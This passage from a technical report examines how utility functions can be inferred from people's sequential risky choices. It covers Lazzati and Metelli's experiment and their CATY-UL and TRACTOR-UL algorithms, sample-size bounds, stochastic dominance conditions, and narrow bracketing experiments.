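| 14 | 25 | 11 | 44 | 17 | 21 | 25 |
| 15 | 60 | 28 | 91 | 51 | 48 | 70 |
| Mean | 28 | 13 | 45 | 22 | 23 | 30 |

The square root has the lowest mean, at 13%. Lazzati and Metelli conclude that it describes the participants better than linear utility does. Their table does not support their further claim that it outperforms each participant's own utility function. The square root scores better for 12 participants and ties for participant 11. For participant 4, the own utility scores 0% and the square root 1%, a small difference that could come from rounding or from the simulations. Participant 10 is a clear exception, with 2% for the own utility and 25% for the square root.

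Participants 4, 9 and 11 score 1% under all three standard functions. Lazzati and Metelli cite participants 4 and 11 as evidence that choices in a single problem can't identify a person's utility function. We would expect such scores in a game where nearly the same policy is optimal under all three functions, because a person who follows that policy fits all of them.

### Do single-choice utilities carry over?

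If the standard gamble measured a person's utility perfectly and the person maximised expected utility in the game, their own-utility score would be zero. The mean score was 22%, so participants gave up an average of 22% of the expected utility available to them, as measured by their own answers about single gambles.

The mean hides large differences in own-utility scores between similar players. Participants 2, 8, 10 and 15 were the most cautious, or at least gave up the most money on average, between 56% and 62% of the best average return. Their scores under the square root and the square are also close together, but their own-utility scores are 76%, 34%, 2% and 51% respectively. The standard gamble explains almost all of participant 10's policy, but for participant 2 it does worse than assuming that the person cares only about the average.

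Participant 9 had the opposite problem, playing almost perfectly under all three standard functions but scoring 10% under their own. Their answers about single gambles imply that they should have played differently.

Lazzati and Metelli suggest two reasons why the participants' own utility functions did worse than the square root. People have a limited ability to calculate, so they may be unable to apply a utility function for single choices to a sequence of five. The square root may also suit this simple game but do worse in others. Lazzati and Metelli leave further analysis to future work.

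Another possible cause is error in the standard gamble, where a participant who planned carefully in the game may have misjudged the small probabilities. Or attitudes to risk may really differ between the two settings. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) reports a gambling experiment in which people's measured risk aversion changed between conditions. The study with 15 people can't separate these explanations, since it includes only one sequential game and one measurement of each person's utility.

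Participants' own utility functions did contain some information. They scored better than linear utility for ten participants, equally well for two and worse for three. But some of this advantage may come from how relative scores treat curved functions. Scoring each participant's policy with the other 14 people's utility functions would be one way to check. If a person's own function did no better than another participant's, we would have learned little from the standard gamble about how that person plays.

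### How much of the square root's lead is real?

Relative non-compatibility favours concave functions even when there is no risk. Suppose that a person can have €100 for certain but takes €50 for certain instead. They lose half the money under any utility function, but their relative non-compatibility is

- 1 − √50/√100 = 29% under the square root,
- 1 − 50/100 = 50% under linear utility,
- 1 − 50²/100² = 75% under the square.

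These are in the same order as the mean scores in the experiment. To remove the effect, we can convert each score to a loss in certainty equivalent, as a share of the best certainty equivalent available. All three standard functions have the form U(x) = c·x^γ, where c is a positive constant. If the relative non-compatibility is r, the policy has an expected utility of (1 − r)J*(U). Taking the inverse of U then gives

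share of certainty equivalent lost = 1 − (1 − r)^(1/γ).

For the square root, γ is ½ and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − r)². For linear utility, the score stays the same. For the square, the formula is 1 − √(1 − r). Participant 1's scores of 16%, 39% and 70% therefore become

- 1 − 0.84² = 29%,
- 39%,
- 1 − √0.30 = 45%.

The last two columns of the table apply this conversion to every participant. The converted figures were calculated for this report from rounded percentages and were not published by Lazzati and Metelli. Rounding can shift each figure by up to about one percentage point.

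The means are now about 23% for the square root, 28% for linear utility and 30% for the square. The order is the same, but the gap between first and last has shrunk from 32 percentage points to seven. The square root is still the best for ten participants. For participant 6, the square is now the best, at 23% against 29% for the square root, which reverses the original result. The other four participants show no clear difference between the best two functions.

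The margin also depends on whether we report the loss as a percentage or in euros. The game is worth less to a cautious player, so the same percentage loss is less money. The best certainty equivalent is about €568 under the square root, €797 under linear utility and €1,208 under the square. The mean losses are then about €131, €223 and €363, again a wide gap. The square root comes first in all these versions, but the size of its lead varies.

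The square root also predicts people's choices no better than linear utility does, despite its lower score. The two functions recommend the same action in all 33 situations, so they match the same number of each participant's answers. The square root scores better because it assigns a smaller loss to the participants' departures from that policy. A player who settles for a modest but fairly safe total gives up a lot of money on average, but a cautious person would mind this less.

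We can't convert the own-utility scores this way because the conversion requires each person's complete utility function, and Lazzati and Metelli published those only as graphs. We therefore don't know how much of the gap between 22% and 13% is due to scale.

### Larger and paid experiments

Houser, Keane and McCabe (2002), in *Behavior in a Dynamic Decision Problem*, studied 139 students in a harder game with real payments. The students made 15 choices between two options. The second option paid more on average at first. After a student had chosen the first option six times, it paid a bonus of 7,500 points each of the next four times the student chose it. Students lost 5,000 points whenever they switched back to it from the second option. Random amounts also changed the payoffs in every round, so only a computer could find the optimal policy.

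The students could practise as much as they liked, and on average they played 66 practice games before the one that counted. Houser and colleagues then sorted them into three groups according to the rules they seemed to follow:

- More than a third were "near rational" and earned only about 2% less than the optimal policy would have earned them.
- Another 40% were "fatalists", who played as if they underestimated how much their choices affected later payoffs. They lost about 12%.
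- About a quarter were "confused" and lost about 19%.

These losses are relative non-compatibilities with linear utility. If we take the groups as 35%, 40% and 25% of the students, the mean is about 10%, compared with 28% for Lazzati and Metelli's participants. But mistakes lead to different losses in the two games. In the students' game, a player who always takes the highest immediate payoff loses 25%. In the four-level game, a player who always doubles, except when climbing out of Low, loses about 71%. Each group lost roughly two-fifths as much as the short-sighted player in its own game, so the lower percentage does not show that the students played better.

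We can't tell from the experiment how much of the loss came from caution. Houser and colleagues mention that some people may not be trying to maximise their average earnings, but they did not fit a utility function for money. The confused group practised the most, which suggests their losses did not come from a lack of effort.

In *Heuristic and optimal policy computations in the human brain during sequential decision-making* (2018), Korn and Bach used a game in which participants had to keep an energy bar above zero for five steps. At each step they could wait, which used one point of energy, or forage, which gained energy if it succeeded and lost two points if it failed. The screen showed the chance of success. Participants earned money for a round only if they survived all five steps, so caution can't explain mistakes.

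With a single prize, the policy with the highest chance of survival is optimal under every increasing utility function, so departing from it is a mistake whatever the person's attitude to risk. In both of Korn and Bach's samples, with 28 and 21 people, the best single predictor of a choice was the chance that foraging would succeed at that step. In the larger sample, the optimal five-step policy explained some of the remaining choices. People planned ahead to some extent but relied mainly on the shortcut of considering only the current step. If Lazzati and Metelli's participants did the same, part of their 22% loss comes from the shortcut and would remain even if the standard gamble had measured their utility perfectly.

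Repeated play makes such errors easier to detect. In an experiment described in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013), 30 people played 80 rounds of an investment game with three decisions per round, or 7,200 decisions in total. They invested between €0 and €3 each time, and the amount determined which of seven states came next. The path with the highest average reward required risky investments. Each person started from the same state 80 times, so researchers can see how much that person's choices vary in the same situation, which the questionnaire with 33 situations does not allow.

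Xu and Ji (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model*, build such variation into their model, which gives each person a number β and assumes that the chance of choosing an action is proportional to exp(β × value of the action). A person with β near zero chooses almost at random, and a person with a high β nearly always picks the best action. In records from an educational science game called AQUALAB, players with a higher β tended to earn more reward and complete more tasks. No money was at stake, and the model has no separate utility function for risk. Xu and Ji point out that an earlier model of this type can lead researchers to mistake differences in people's goals for differences in ability. A model like this, applied to the four-level game with average earnings as the goal, would probably rate participant 10 as a poor player, even though their choices fit their own utility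 function almost perfectly.

Another recent experiment, *One at a Time?* (2026), controlled the cost of mistakes. Participants decided how to assign patients in an emergency department and received a bonus that depended on the result, $3.96 on average. The researchers adjusted the game so that the optimal strategy raised the expected bonus by about 15% in each of four versions, which made it unlikely that different stakes caused any difference in behaviour between versions. However, each participant made only one paid decision, which is too little to reveal a complete policy or to show whether past earnings would have changed it.

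## Estimating non-compatibility from limited data and searching for a better utility

The participants in Lazzati and Metelli's experiment described their policies in advance. If we have such a description and know the probabilities in the game, we can calculate non-compatibility exactly. Often, though, we can only watch someone play a limited number of times. The returns we see then depend on luck as well as the person's choices, so we have to estimate non-compatibility.

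### Asking for a policy and watching it

Suppose we watch a player who always takes the €50 in the two-stage game, and we test linear utility. The true non-compatibility is €10, because the player averages €100 and the best policy averages €110. Each play ends with €50 or €150, so the return has a standard deviation of €50. After 100 plays, the average return has a standard error of 50/√100 = €5, so the estimated non-compatibility will usually lie between €0 and €20. If the coin pays €100 in 61 of the 100 plays, which is unlikely, the estimate is −€1, although the true value can never be negative. Reducing the standard error to €1 takes 2,500 plays.

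Small losses are even harder to detect. With the square-root utility, the same player loses only 0.084, while the utility of the return has a standard deviation of about 2.59. After 100 plays, the standard error is three times as large as the loss.

All of this noise comes from the coin. If we record the player's choices as well as the returns, we can reconstruct the policy and calculate its value exactly. When a person always does the same thing at a given choice point, we only need to see each point once. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a bound that applies here. The chance that N plays miss at least one of the states a person visits is at most

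(number of states) × (1 − p)^N,

where p is the chance that a single play passes through the rarest of them. The two-stage game has two choice points, each with a chance of one half, so ten plays miss one of them only 0.2% of the time. With 50 choice points, the rarest of which comes up in 1% of plays, we need about 690 plays to bring the bound down to 5%.

This shortcut fails if we leave out something the person responds to, such as past earnings. It is also less reliable for people who vary their choices. For example, someone who gambles one time in 20 has about an 8% chance of making only cautious choices in 50 observations.

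Simulating a known policy adds avoidable noise. Lazzati and Metelli simulated each policy 10,000 times in their experiment. Under the policy with the highest average return, the total return has a standard deviation of about €907. If a participant's returns vary as much, the estimated loss has a standard error of about €13 in one run and about €6, or 0.7% of the best average return, after averaging five runs. The 1% loss estimated for participants 4, 9 and 11 under linear utility is therefore hard to distinguish from zero.

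### How CATY-UL tests a utility function

Lazzati and Metelli wrote a program called CATY-UL (Compatibility for Utility Learning) for cases where we can watch a person play but don't know the chances in the game. It requires a simulator that, for any state, action and time step, draws a possible next state. The program works as follows:

1. Estimate the person's return distribution. Add up the rewards in each observed play and place the total on a grid of amounts. A total between two grid amounts counts partly towards each. On a €10 grid, €52 counts 80% towards €50 and 20% towards €60, which preserves the average.
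2. Estimate the chances of moving between states. Try every action in every state and time step equally often in the simulator, and record how often each next state follows.
3. Use the estimated chances to calculate the best expected utility, working backwards with the running total in the state.
4. Subtract the person's estimated expected utility from the best value.
5. Repeat for any other problems the person has faced, add up the results, and accept the utility function if the sum is at most the threshold Δ.

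The first step uses only returns, so it works no matter what the person's choices depend on. Using only returns also means that the estimate includes the noise from the coin.

If we estimate the chances from 100 samples for the coin and another 100 for the gamble, the standard error of the always-safe player's estimated loss under linear utility rises from €5 to about €9. The estimated best value is also about 12 cents too high on average, because the calculation picks whichever action looks better in the samples.

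Without a simulator, observed plays may not be enough, however many we collect. If a player never gambles, we learn nothing about the chance of winning. If that chance could be anything from 0 to 100%, the best average return could be between €100 and €170, and the player's loss between €0 and €70. Lazzati and colleagues showed that the same difficulty arises when learning rewards from a fixed set of data, and defined "robust" versions of compatibility for that setting.

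### What the test guarantees

Theorem 5.1 in Lazzati and Metelli's paper gives the amount of data CATY-UL needs. The tester picks a margin ε and a small probability of failure δ. With enough data, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that CATY-UL accepts every utility function whose total non-compatibility is at most Δ − ε and rejects every one above Δ + ε.

The theorem guarantees nothing for losses between Δ − ε and Δ + ε. Suppose we test linear utility in the two-stage game with a threshold of €8 and a margin of €3. The program should accept losses of up to €5, such as safe–risky's, and reject losses above €11. Safe–safe loses €10, so the program may accept or reject it. With better data, we could reduce the margin to €1, and the program should then reject safe–safe.

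A threshold of zero doesn't work with limited data. The theorem would then guarantee acceptance only for functions with negative non-compatibility, which is impossible. A player who always gambles fits linear utility perfectly, but about half the time the player will be slightly unlucky and the estimated loss will be above zero. The theorem guarantees that a perfect fit is accepted only if the threshold is at least as large as the margin.

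How much data we need depends on whether we test one utility function or many. In the table, N is the number of problems, H the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions. L is the steepest slope we allow, and utilities run from 0 to H. The formulas leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Data needed for each problem | One utility | Many utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Plays by the person | N²H²/ε² | N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴ |
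| Samples from the simulator | N²SAH⁴/ε² | N²S²AH⁵/ε² |

If we halve the margin, the person must play four times as often when we test one function and 16 times as often when we test many. If we add problems, the person must also play each one more often, because the errors add up.

Testing one function requires only one accurate average, the person's expected utility. With many functions, the same plays have to give accurate averages for all of them, and some functions will magnify whatever was unusual about those plays. For example, if the coin landed in the player's favor unusually often, the average will be much too high for a function that values €150 especially highly. The proof for many functions therefore controls the error at every amount on the grid. This multiplies the number of plays needed by the number of grid amounts, which grows as the margin shrinks.

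We need more simulator samples for a similar reason. If we know the utility function in advance, the estimated probabilities only have to be accurate enough for that function. Lazzati and colleagues draw the same distinction in reward learning, between exploring with a known reward function and exploring before the function is revealed.

We need much less extra data if we search only a short list of utility functions, fixed before looking at the data. We can apply the guarantee for a single function to each candidate and divide the allowed probability of failure among them. In the two-stage game, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, requires about 3,600 plays to estimate one expected utility to within 5 points on a scale from 0 to 220, with 95% confidence. Four utility functions require about 4,900 plays, and 1,000 functions require about 10,300. These numbers are cautious because they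 hold for any return distribution. For the always-safe player with linear utility, about 380 plays are enough.

The theorem's grid can also be much finer than necessary. In the four-level game, with a slope limit of 10 and a margin of 0.1 (€100 under linear utility), the grid would have about 18 million amounts. But every payment in that game is a multiple of €10, so a €10 grid requires no rounding.

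Neither the theorem nor Wu and Xu's bound on rounding errors covers the square root, because it is too steep near zero. Replacing the curve with a straight line over the first few euros would make the theorem apply.

### How TRACTOR-UL searches for a utility function

CATY-UL tests functions that we supply. Lazzati and Metelli's other program, TRACTOR-UL, searches for a function with low non-compatibility. If we know the optimal policy for the current U, we can write the non-compatibility as

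sum over totals x of U(x) × [optimal policy's chance of x − person's chance of x].

To reduce this sum, the program lowers U at totals that the optimal policy reaches more often than the person does, and raises it at totals that the person reaches more often. It repeats these steps:

1. Find the optimal policy for the current U and simulate it to estimate its return distribution.
2. At each total, subtract the person's estimated chance from the optimal policy's chance, multiply the difference by a step size, and subtract the result from U.
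3. Replace the new U with the closest function that never decreases, stays within the slope limit and has the required values at the two ends of the scale. This replacement is called a projection.

After a set number of rounds, the program returns the average of the functions it has tried, including the one it started from.

We can do one round by hand for the always-safe player, starting from linear utility and using a step size of 4. The optimal policy for linear utility is risky–risky. To keep the arithmetic short, we track only the six totals that can occur.

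| Total | €0 | €50 | €100 | €120 | €150 | €220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's chance | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Optimal policy's chance | ¼ | 0 | ¼ | ¼ | 0 | ¼ |
| U at the start | 0 | 50 | 100 | 120 | 150 | 220 |
| U before projection | −1 | 52 | 99 | 119 | 152 | 219 |
| U after projection | 0 | 52 | 99 | 119 | 152 | 220 |

U rises at the two totals that the player reaches and falls at the other four. The projection only resets the end values, because the new values are already in increasing order. The non-compatibility falls from 10 to 7.5. Risky–risky is still optimal, so the next rounds make the same changes, and after four rounds the values are 0, 58, 96, 116, 158 and 220. The safe €50 is now exactly as good as the gamble after either result of the coin, and the non-compatibility is zero.

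A very large step also works here. With a step size of 1,000, the projection returns 0, 90, 90, 90, 220 and 220 after one round, if the slope limit allows it. Safe–safe is optimal for this function, but the function is strange because a person with this utility would not care whether they received €50 or €120. TRACTOR-UL allows such flat stretches because, in some cases, the set of strictly increasing functions has no closest member to project onto.

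By Theorem 5.2, with enough data and rounds, the program very probably finds a function whose total non-compatibility is at most ε. It needs as much data as CATY-UL does for many functions, because the search could end at any of them. The number of rounds grows in proportion to N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴. The theorem assumes that the program projects exactly and that some function within the slope limit fits the person's policy perfectly. If none does, the lowest possible total non-compatibility may be above zero.

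With too few plays, the search can fit the utility function to luck rather than to the player's preferences. Suppose the coin paid €100 in 60 of the always-safe player's 100 plays. Even when the program reaches a function for which safe–safe is optimal, the two distributions differ, because the optimal policy ends with €150 half the time and the player ended with it 60% of the time. The program therefore keeps raising U(150) and lowering U(50), although the player had no control over the coin.

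### The simulations

Lazzati and Metelli tried TRACTOR-UL on the policy of participant 10, whom they chose arbitrarily. This participant's returns were often around €500, while the optimal policy under the square-root utility more often ended below €300 or above €1,000. They ran the search for 70 rounds from three starting utilities (linear, square root and square) with six step sizes between 0.01 and 10,000, and repeated each combination five times.

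A step size of 100 worked best. Steps of 10,000 did worse, and steps of 0.01 or 0.5 hardly changed the utility function in 70 rounds. Lazzati and Metelli give two reasons why large steps helped. First, many functions fit a single policy, including some with flat stretches that large steps reach quickly. Second, the projection cancels much of each change. For example, if we start from linear utility on a €10 grid and raise U(50) from 50 to 150, the function falls between €50 and €60. The projection corrects this by setting U to 90 at €50, €60, €70 and €80, so U(50) rises by only 40 instead of 100.

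Some of the fitted functions were flat between €1,000 and €3,000. This may be because the search kept lowering U at high totals that the optimal policy reached more often than the participant did, until lowering it further would have made U fall as the total rose. That explanation is more plausible than participant 10 seeing no benefit in receiving the extra €2,000.

The researchers also generated random problems. For each one, they computed the optimal policy for an S-shaped utility function, convex for small returns and concave for large ones, and added noise to the policy to imitate a person. Three sets of runs used problems with 20 states and 5 actions, 100 states and 10 actions, and 1,000 states and 20 actions. Two other sets used 5 and 20 environments, which are separate problems that the same simulated person had to solve.

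Reaching a given non-compatibility took more rounds with more environments, but not with more states and actions. This agrees with Theorem 5.2, where the number of rounds depends on N but not on S or A. Each round still takes longer in a larger problem because the program has to recompute the optimal policy.

The best step size on the random problems was 1. Lazzati and Metelli explain that fewer functions fit several environments at once, so the search needs smaller steps to find them. But they report the same best step size for all five sets of runs, and three of these apparently used a single environment, so the number of environments probably isn't the whole explanation. These runs test how well the search works when, apart from the added noise, a suitable utility function exists, so they can't show whether real people have one.

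### Why the starting function matters

For participant 10, Lazzati and Metelli found that the starting function had little effect on the shape of the fitted function but did affect its "location". The two-stage game shows why the start can matter. When many functions fit a policy perfectly, the search tends to end at one near its starting point.

Starting from linear utility, the search reached a perfect fit for the always-safe player with U(50) = 58 and U(150) = 158. If we instead start from a square-root utility scaled to run from 0 to 220, safe–risky is optimal. The player already makes the best choice after €0, so the search changes U only at €100 and €150. After two rounds with a step size of 4, the search again reaches a perfect fit, with U(50) ≈ 105 and U(150) ≈ 186.

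The two functions give different predictions when this player faces a new choice between €50 for sure and an even chance of €150 or nothing. Under the function that began as linear, the gamble is worth 79 and the sure amount 58, so the player should gamble. Under the function that began as the square root, the gamble is worth about 93 and the sure amount 105, so the player should take the €50. More plays of the original game can't show which prediction is right, because both functions already fit the player's policy perfectly. Running the search from several starting functions would reveal the disagreement, and choices in other problems might resolve it.

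## When no utility function fits the choices

TRACTOR-UL's guarantee assumes that some utility function fits the person's policy perfectly. For some policies, no such function exists. Taking a sure €150 instead of a sure €200 is an obvious example, but even a policy that looks reasonable can be incompatible with every utility function.

In a finite problem, meaning one with a limited number of states, actions and steps, there is an exact condition:

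*A policy is optimal for some strictly increasing utility function if and only if no achievable return distribution dominates its own.*

The achievable distributions include mixtures, which a person obtains by choosing between policies at random. Lazzati and Metelli define the feasible set for a person who maximises expected utility, so it always contains that person's own utility function. For anyone else, the set is empty exactly when some achievable distribution dominates that person's distribution.

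### Why mixtures matter

Suppose that a player can choose between three options, A, B and C, with the following chances.

| Option | €0 | €1 | €2 | At least €1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| B | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| Coin flip between A and B | 25% | 50% | 25% | 75% |

A doesn't dominate C, because it never pays €2. B doesn't dominate C either, because it is less likely to pay at least €1. But a player who flips a coin to choose between A and B has a better chance of winning at least €1 than C offers, and also a better chance of winning at least €2.

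This counts against C even if the player would never decide by flipping a coin. If we set U(0) = 0 and U(2) = 1, the expected utility of C is 0.2 + 0.5 U(1). A is better than C whenever U(1) is above 0.4, and B is better than C whenever U(1) is below 0.6. Every value of U(1) meets at least one of these conditions, so everyone who maximises expected utility prefers A or B to C, although they may disagree about which.

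The non-compatibility of C is

max(U(1), 0.5) − 0.5 U(1) − 0.2.

Its lowest value is 0.05, at U(1) = 0.5.

A test that compares policies only in pairs would miss such cases, and they may be common. Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, studied problems with several kinds of reward, such as the effectiveness and the comfort of a medical treatment. To give a decision-maker a short list of policies, they first removed every policy that another single policy dominated, using a version of dominance for several rewards. Then they removed every policy that a mixture dominated. In random problems with 5 states, the second step removed about 4% of the remaining policies, compared with 39% with 10 states and 47% with 15. These are averages over only five problems of each size, all with two kinds of reward, and the program merged similar distributions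 to keep the lists manageable. The shares could be quite different when money is the only reward.

### Proof of the condition

Let x₀ < x₁ < … < xₙ be the possible totals, and let qₖ be a policy's chance of reaching at least xₖ. We can build up the expected utility one step at a time:

J(U, policy) = U(x₀) + q₁[U(x₁) − U(x₀)] + … + qₙ[U(xₙ) − U(xₙ₋₁)].

If U is strictly increasing, every bracket is positive. Conversely, given any n positive numbers, we can construct a strictly increasing U by starting at U(x₀) = 0, adding the numbers one by one to get U at the other totals, and joining the points with straight lines. Looking for a utility function therefore amounts to looking for n positive weights.

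One half of the proof starts with a distribution that dominates the person's. All its chances are at least as high as the person's and at least one is higher, so its weighted sum is larger for any positive weights. If this distribution is a mixture of policies, its expected utility is an average of theirs, so at least one of them has a higher expected utility than the person's policy.

For the other half, we treat each policy as a point with coordinates q₁, …, qₙ. A finite problem has finitely many policies that don't randomise, and mixtures fill in the space between their points. The result is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners. We have to show that every undominated point of a polytope maximises some sum of the coordinates with positive weights.

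Call the person's point p, and consider two problems:

1. Among all mixtures whose chances are at least as high as those in p, find the largest total gain, (q₁ − p₁) + … + (qₙ − pₙ).
2. Among all utility functions that rise by at least 1 from each total to the next, find the lowest non-compatibility with the person's policy.

Both problems are linear programs, which means that the quantity to optimise and the constraints are all weighted sums. They are also duals of each other, so by a standard theorem they have the same optimal value. If nothing dominates p, that value is zero for both problems, so some strictly increasing utility function makes the policy optimal.

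For C, the coin flip raises both chances by 0.05, for a total gain of 0.1. The matching utility function is U(0) = 0, U(1) = 1 and U(2) = 2, which makes A and B worth 1 each and C worth 0.9. Halving these utilities reduces the gap from 0.1 to the 0.05 we found before.

The proof depends on the flat sides because, for convex sets in general, the theorems in Border's *Separating Hyperplane Theorems* (2016) guarantee only that no weight is negative and at least one is positive. A weight of zero would make U constant between two totals.

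An example with infinitely many options shows how this can happen. A player picks any number t from 0 to ½. They receive nothing with probability t², €2 with probability t/2, and €1 otherwise. Picking t = 0 gives €1 for certain. No other option dominates it, because every other t carries some risk of receiving nothing. But t = 0.001 offers a one-in-2,000 chance of gaining an extra euro against a one-in-a-million risk of losing one, and the ratio of the chance of gain to the risk of loss rises as t gets smaller. For any strictly increasing U, however cautious, some small t therefore gives a higher expected utility than t = 0.

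### Published versions

For a single kind of reward, a mixture of distributions dominates another distribution if and only if every decision-maker prefers at least one distribution in the mixture to that other distribution. Röpke and colleagues credit this result to Fishburn's *Convex stochastic dominance with continuous distribution functions* (1974) and to a 1985 paper by Bawa and colleagues, who also turned it into a linear program. For two kinds of reward, Röpke and colleagues proved only that if a mixture dominates a policy, every decision-maker who is risk-averse in a particular sense prefers some policy in the mixture to the dominated one.

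A similar theorem applies to lotteries that assign objects, such as school places, to people. McLennan (2002), in *Ordinal efficiency and the polyhedral separating hyperplane theorem*, proved that if a random assignment cannot be improved by giving everyone a dominating distribution, it maximises the sum of people's expected utilities for some choice of utility functions. Athanassoglou (2010), in *Ordinal efficiency under the lens of duality theory*, constructed these functions from the solution of a dual linear program, much as in the proof above. Carroll (2010) extended the theorem to cases where we know more about each person's utility function than how it ranks the objects.

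### The size of the misfit

When something dominates a policy, we can still measure how closely a utility function can fit it. Suppose U runs from 0 at the lowest total to 1 at the highest. The lowest non-compatibility that such functions can reach or approach equals the largest amount by which a mixture can raise all n chances at once. For C, this amount is 0.05.

It can't be lower, because under any such U, a mixture of policies that raises every chance by 0.05 raises expected utility by at least 0.05, and at least one policy in the mixture does at least as well as the mixture itself. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, from game theory, shows that it isn't higher either.

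This also explains why non-compatibility can be almost zero for the person who takes €150 instead of €200. Both options are certain to pay at least €150, so choosing €200 can't raise the chance of getting at least any amount up to €150, and U can rise almost entirely between €0 and €150. Non-compatibility can also be almost zero if the top of the scale is a total that no policy reaches, which Lazzati and Metelli's convention allows. In the example with A, B and C, if we put the top at €3 and set U(1) = 0.01, U(2) = 0.02 and U(3) = 1, the non-compatibility of C falls to 0.001. Limiting the slope of U prevents this, but too strict a limit can exclude the only functions that fit an undominated policy. Testing for dominance directly with the first linear program is safer.

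The program can describe any achievable distribution by the chance of taking each action at each combination of time step, state and running total, so it doesn't need a list of all policies. These chances only have to satisfy linear constraints that make them add up correctly from one step to the next. The program therefore stays manageable as long as there aren't too many possible totals. For Lazzati and Metelli's experiment, it could distinguish participants whose choices fit none of the four utility functions tested from those whose choices fit no utility function at all, a difference the published scores don't show.

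### Games that can refute expected utility

The two-stage game can't refute expected utility, because a single utility function makes all four of its policies optimal. This is the function we found for the always-safe player by searching from linear utility. It makes the safe €50 and the gamble equally good after either coin result, so even a player who chooses at random in every round fits it perfectly.

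With a small change, the game can refute expected utility. After €0, the player now chooses between €153 for sure and an even chance of €100 or €220. After €100, the choice is still between another €50 and the gamble for €120 or nothing. The gamble now leads to a total of €100 or €220 in both cases, while the safe total is €153 after €0 and €150 after €100.

Suppose a player gambles after the bad toss and plays safe after the good one. They end with €150 half the time, €100 a quarter of the time and €220 a quarter of the time. The opposite policy gives the same chances of €100 and €220, but pays €153 instead of €150 the other half of the time. It dominates the player's policy, so no utility function of the total fits these choices.

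We can use the same test to check whether one utility function fits a person's choices in several problems. We combine the problems into a larger one, in which a die roll determines which of the original problems the person faces. A utility function that fits the larger problem also fits each original problem. Border (1992) similarly proved in *Revealed preference, stochastic dominance, and the expected utility hypothesis* that a person's pattern of choices is either consistent with expected utility or "ex ante dominated for some prior". In the larger problem, the prior gives the probability of each outcome of the die roll.

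The Allais choices are a borderline case. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the person faces the first choice or the second. With the usual answers, they take the sure $1 million in one case and the 10% chance of $5 million in the other, which gives them a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing overall. The opposite answers give exactly the same chances, so neither pattern dominates the other. Both are optimal for a utility function with U(0) = 0 and U($5m) = 1.1 × U($1m).

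The usual Allais answers refute expected utility only if the person isn't indifferent. To check for indifference, we could lower the sure amount to $999,000. If the person still takes it and doesn't change their second answer, the opposite answers dominate theirs, and no utility function fits.

### Plans that are best under another objective

The condition implies that a utility function can fit a person's choices even if they maximise something other than expected utility. Suppose their objective always gives a dominating distribution a higher score, and they choose the highest-scoring plan, with randomised plans allowed, and stick to it. No plan can dominate theirs, because a dominating plan would have scored higher. So some strictly increasing utility function makes their plan optimal in that problem.

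This covers rank-dependent utility if both the utility function and the probability weighting function are strictly increasing. It doesn't cover mean minus variance, which can give a dominated distribution a higher score than the one that dominates it. CVaR is an intermediate case. It never gives the dominating distribution a lower score, but it may give both the same score, so a player who breaks ties badly can end up with a dominated plan.

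Each part of the condition on the person is necessary. Take randomised plans first. Suppose a person with rank-dependent utility sets U(1) = 0.4 and treats a 20% chance as 35%, a 50% chance as 45% and a 70% chance as 70%. In the example with three options, they score A at 0.40 and B at 0.45. They score C at

0.70 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.49,

so they choose C, which no utility function fits. If we also offered them the coin flip between A and B, they would prefer it to C. Under expected utility, adding a randomised option never changes the best score, but here it does.

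Commitment also matters. The myopic CVaR player's objective respects dominance in each comparison, but the policy they follow in the money pump is dominated, because they end up worse off after either toss than if they had refused both swaps.

### Tversky and Kahneman's paired decisions

People do make dominated choices, even in simple problems. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment with two decisions:

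- First decision: take $240 for sure, or a 25% chance of $1,000.
- Second decision: accept a sure loss of $750, or take a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Both decisions counted, so participants had to imagine adding up the two results. The most popular answers were the sure $240 in the first decision and the gamble in the second. As prospect theory predicts, people were cautious about gains but took a risk to avoid a certain loss. The totals are as follows.

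| Pair of answers | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain, risky loss (popular) | +$240 | −$760 |
| Risky gain, sure loss | +$250 | −$750 |

The second pair is the popular pair plus $10. Rabin and Weizsäcker report in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009) that 73% of Tversky and Kahneman's participants chose the popular pair with these hypothetical amounts, and 60% chose it with small amounts of real money. They knew of no theory under which someone who added up the two decisions would choose the popular pair.

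### Narrow bracketing

A person who brackets narrowly makes each choice in isolation, rather than comparing the combined results of all the choices (broad bracketing). Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that narrow bracketing leads almost anyone into dominated choices in some pair of simple, independent decisions. The exceptions are people with linear or exponential utility, or more generally anyone whose attitude to a gamble doesn't change when we add the same sum to every outcome.

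The proof uses the risk premium, which is the average payoff of a gamble minus its certainty equivalent. With the square root, an even chance of €0 or €120 has a risk premium of €30. If we add €100 to both outcomes, the premium falls to about €6. We can exploit this difference with two decisions:

1. €31 for sure, or an even chance of €0 or €120.
2. €154 for sure, or an even chance of €100 or €220.

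The certainty equivalents of the gambles are €30 and €154.16. A narrow bracketer therefore takes the €31 in the first decision and gambles in the second, ending with €131 or €251. The opposite choices would have left them with €154 or €274, €23 more either way.

The argument applies beyond expected utility to any preferences that favour more money and assign every gamble a certainty equivalent, provided that the risk premium changes somewhere. For expected utility, the theorem also covers people who only partly bracket narrowly. Even someone who gives nearly all the weight to the combined result and a tiny weight to each decision on its own will make a dominated choice in some pair of decisions.

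### The experiments

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with 190 people, mostly students, in London. The amounts were £2.40, £7.50 and £10, and the researchers added gains to a £22 fee and subtracted losses from it. Participants learned about the fee a day in advance so that they might think of it as their own money. With real payments, 28% of 53 people chose the dominated pair. With the same amounts but no payments, 34% did, a difference that could be due to chance. With hypothetical amounts 100 times as large, the share was 54%.

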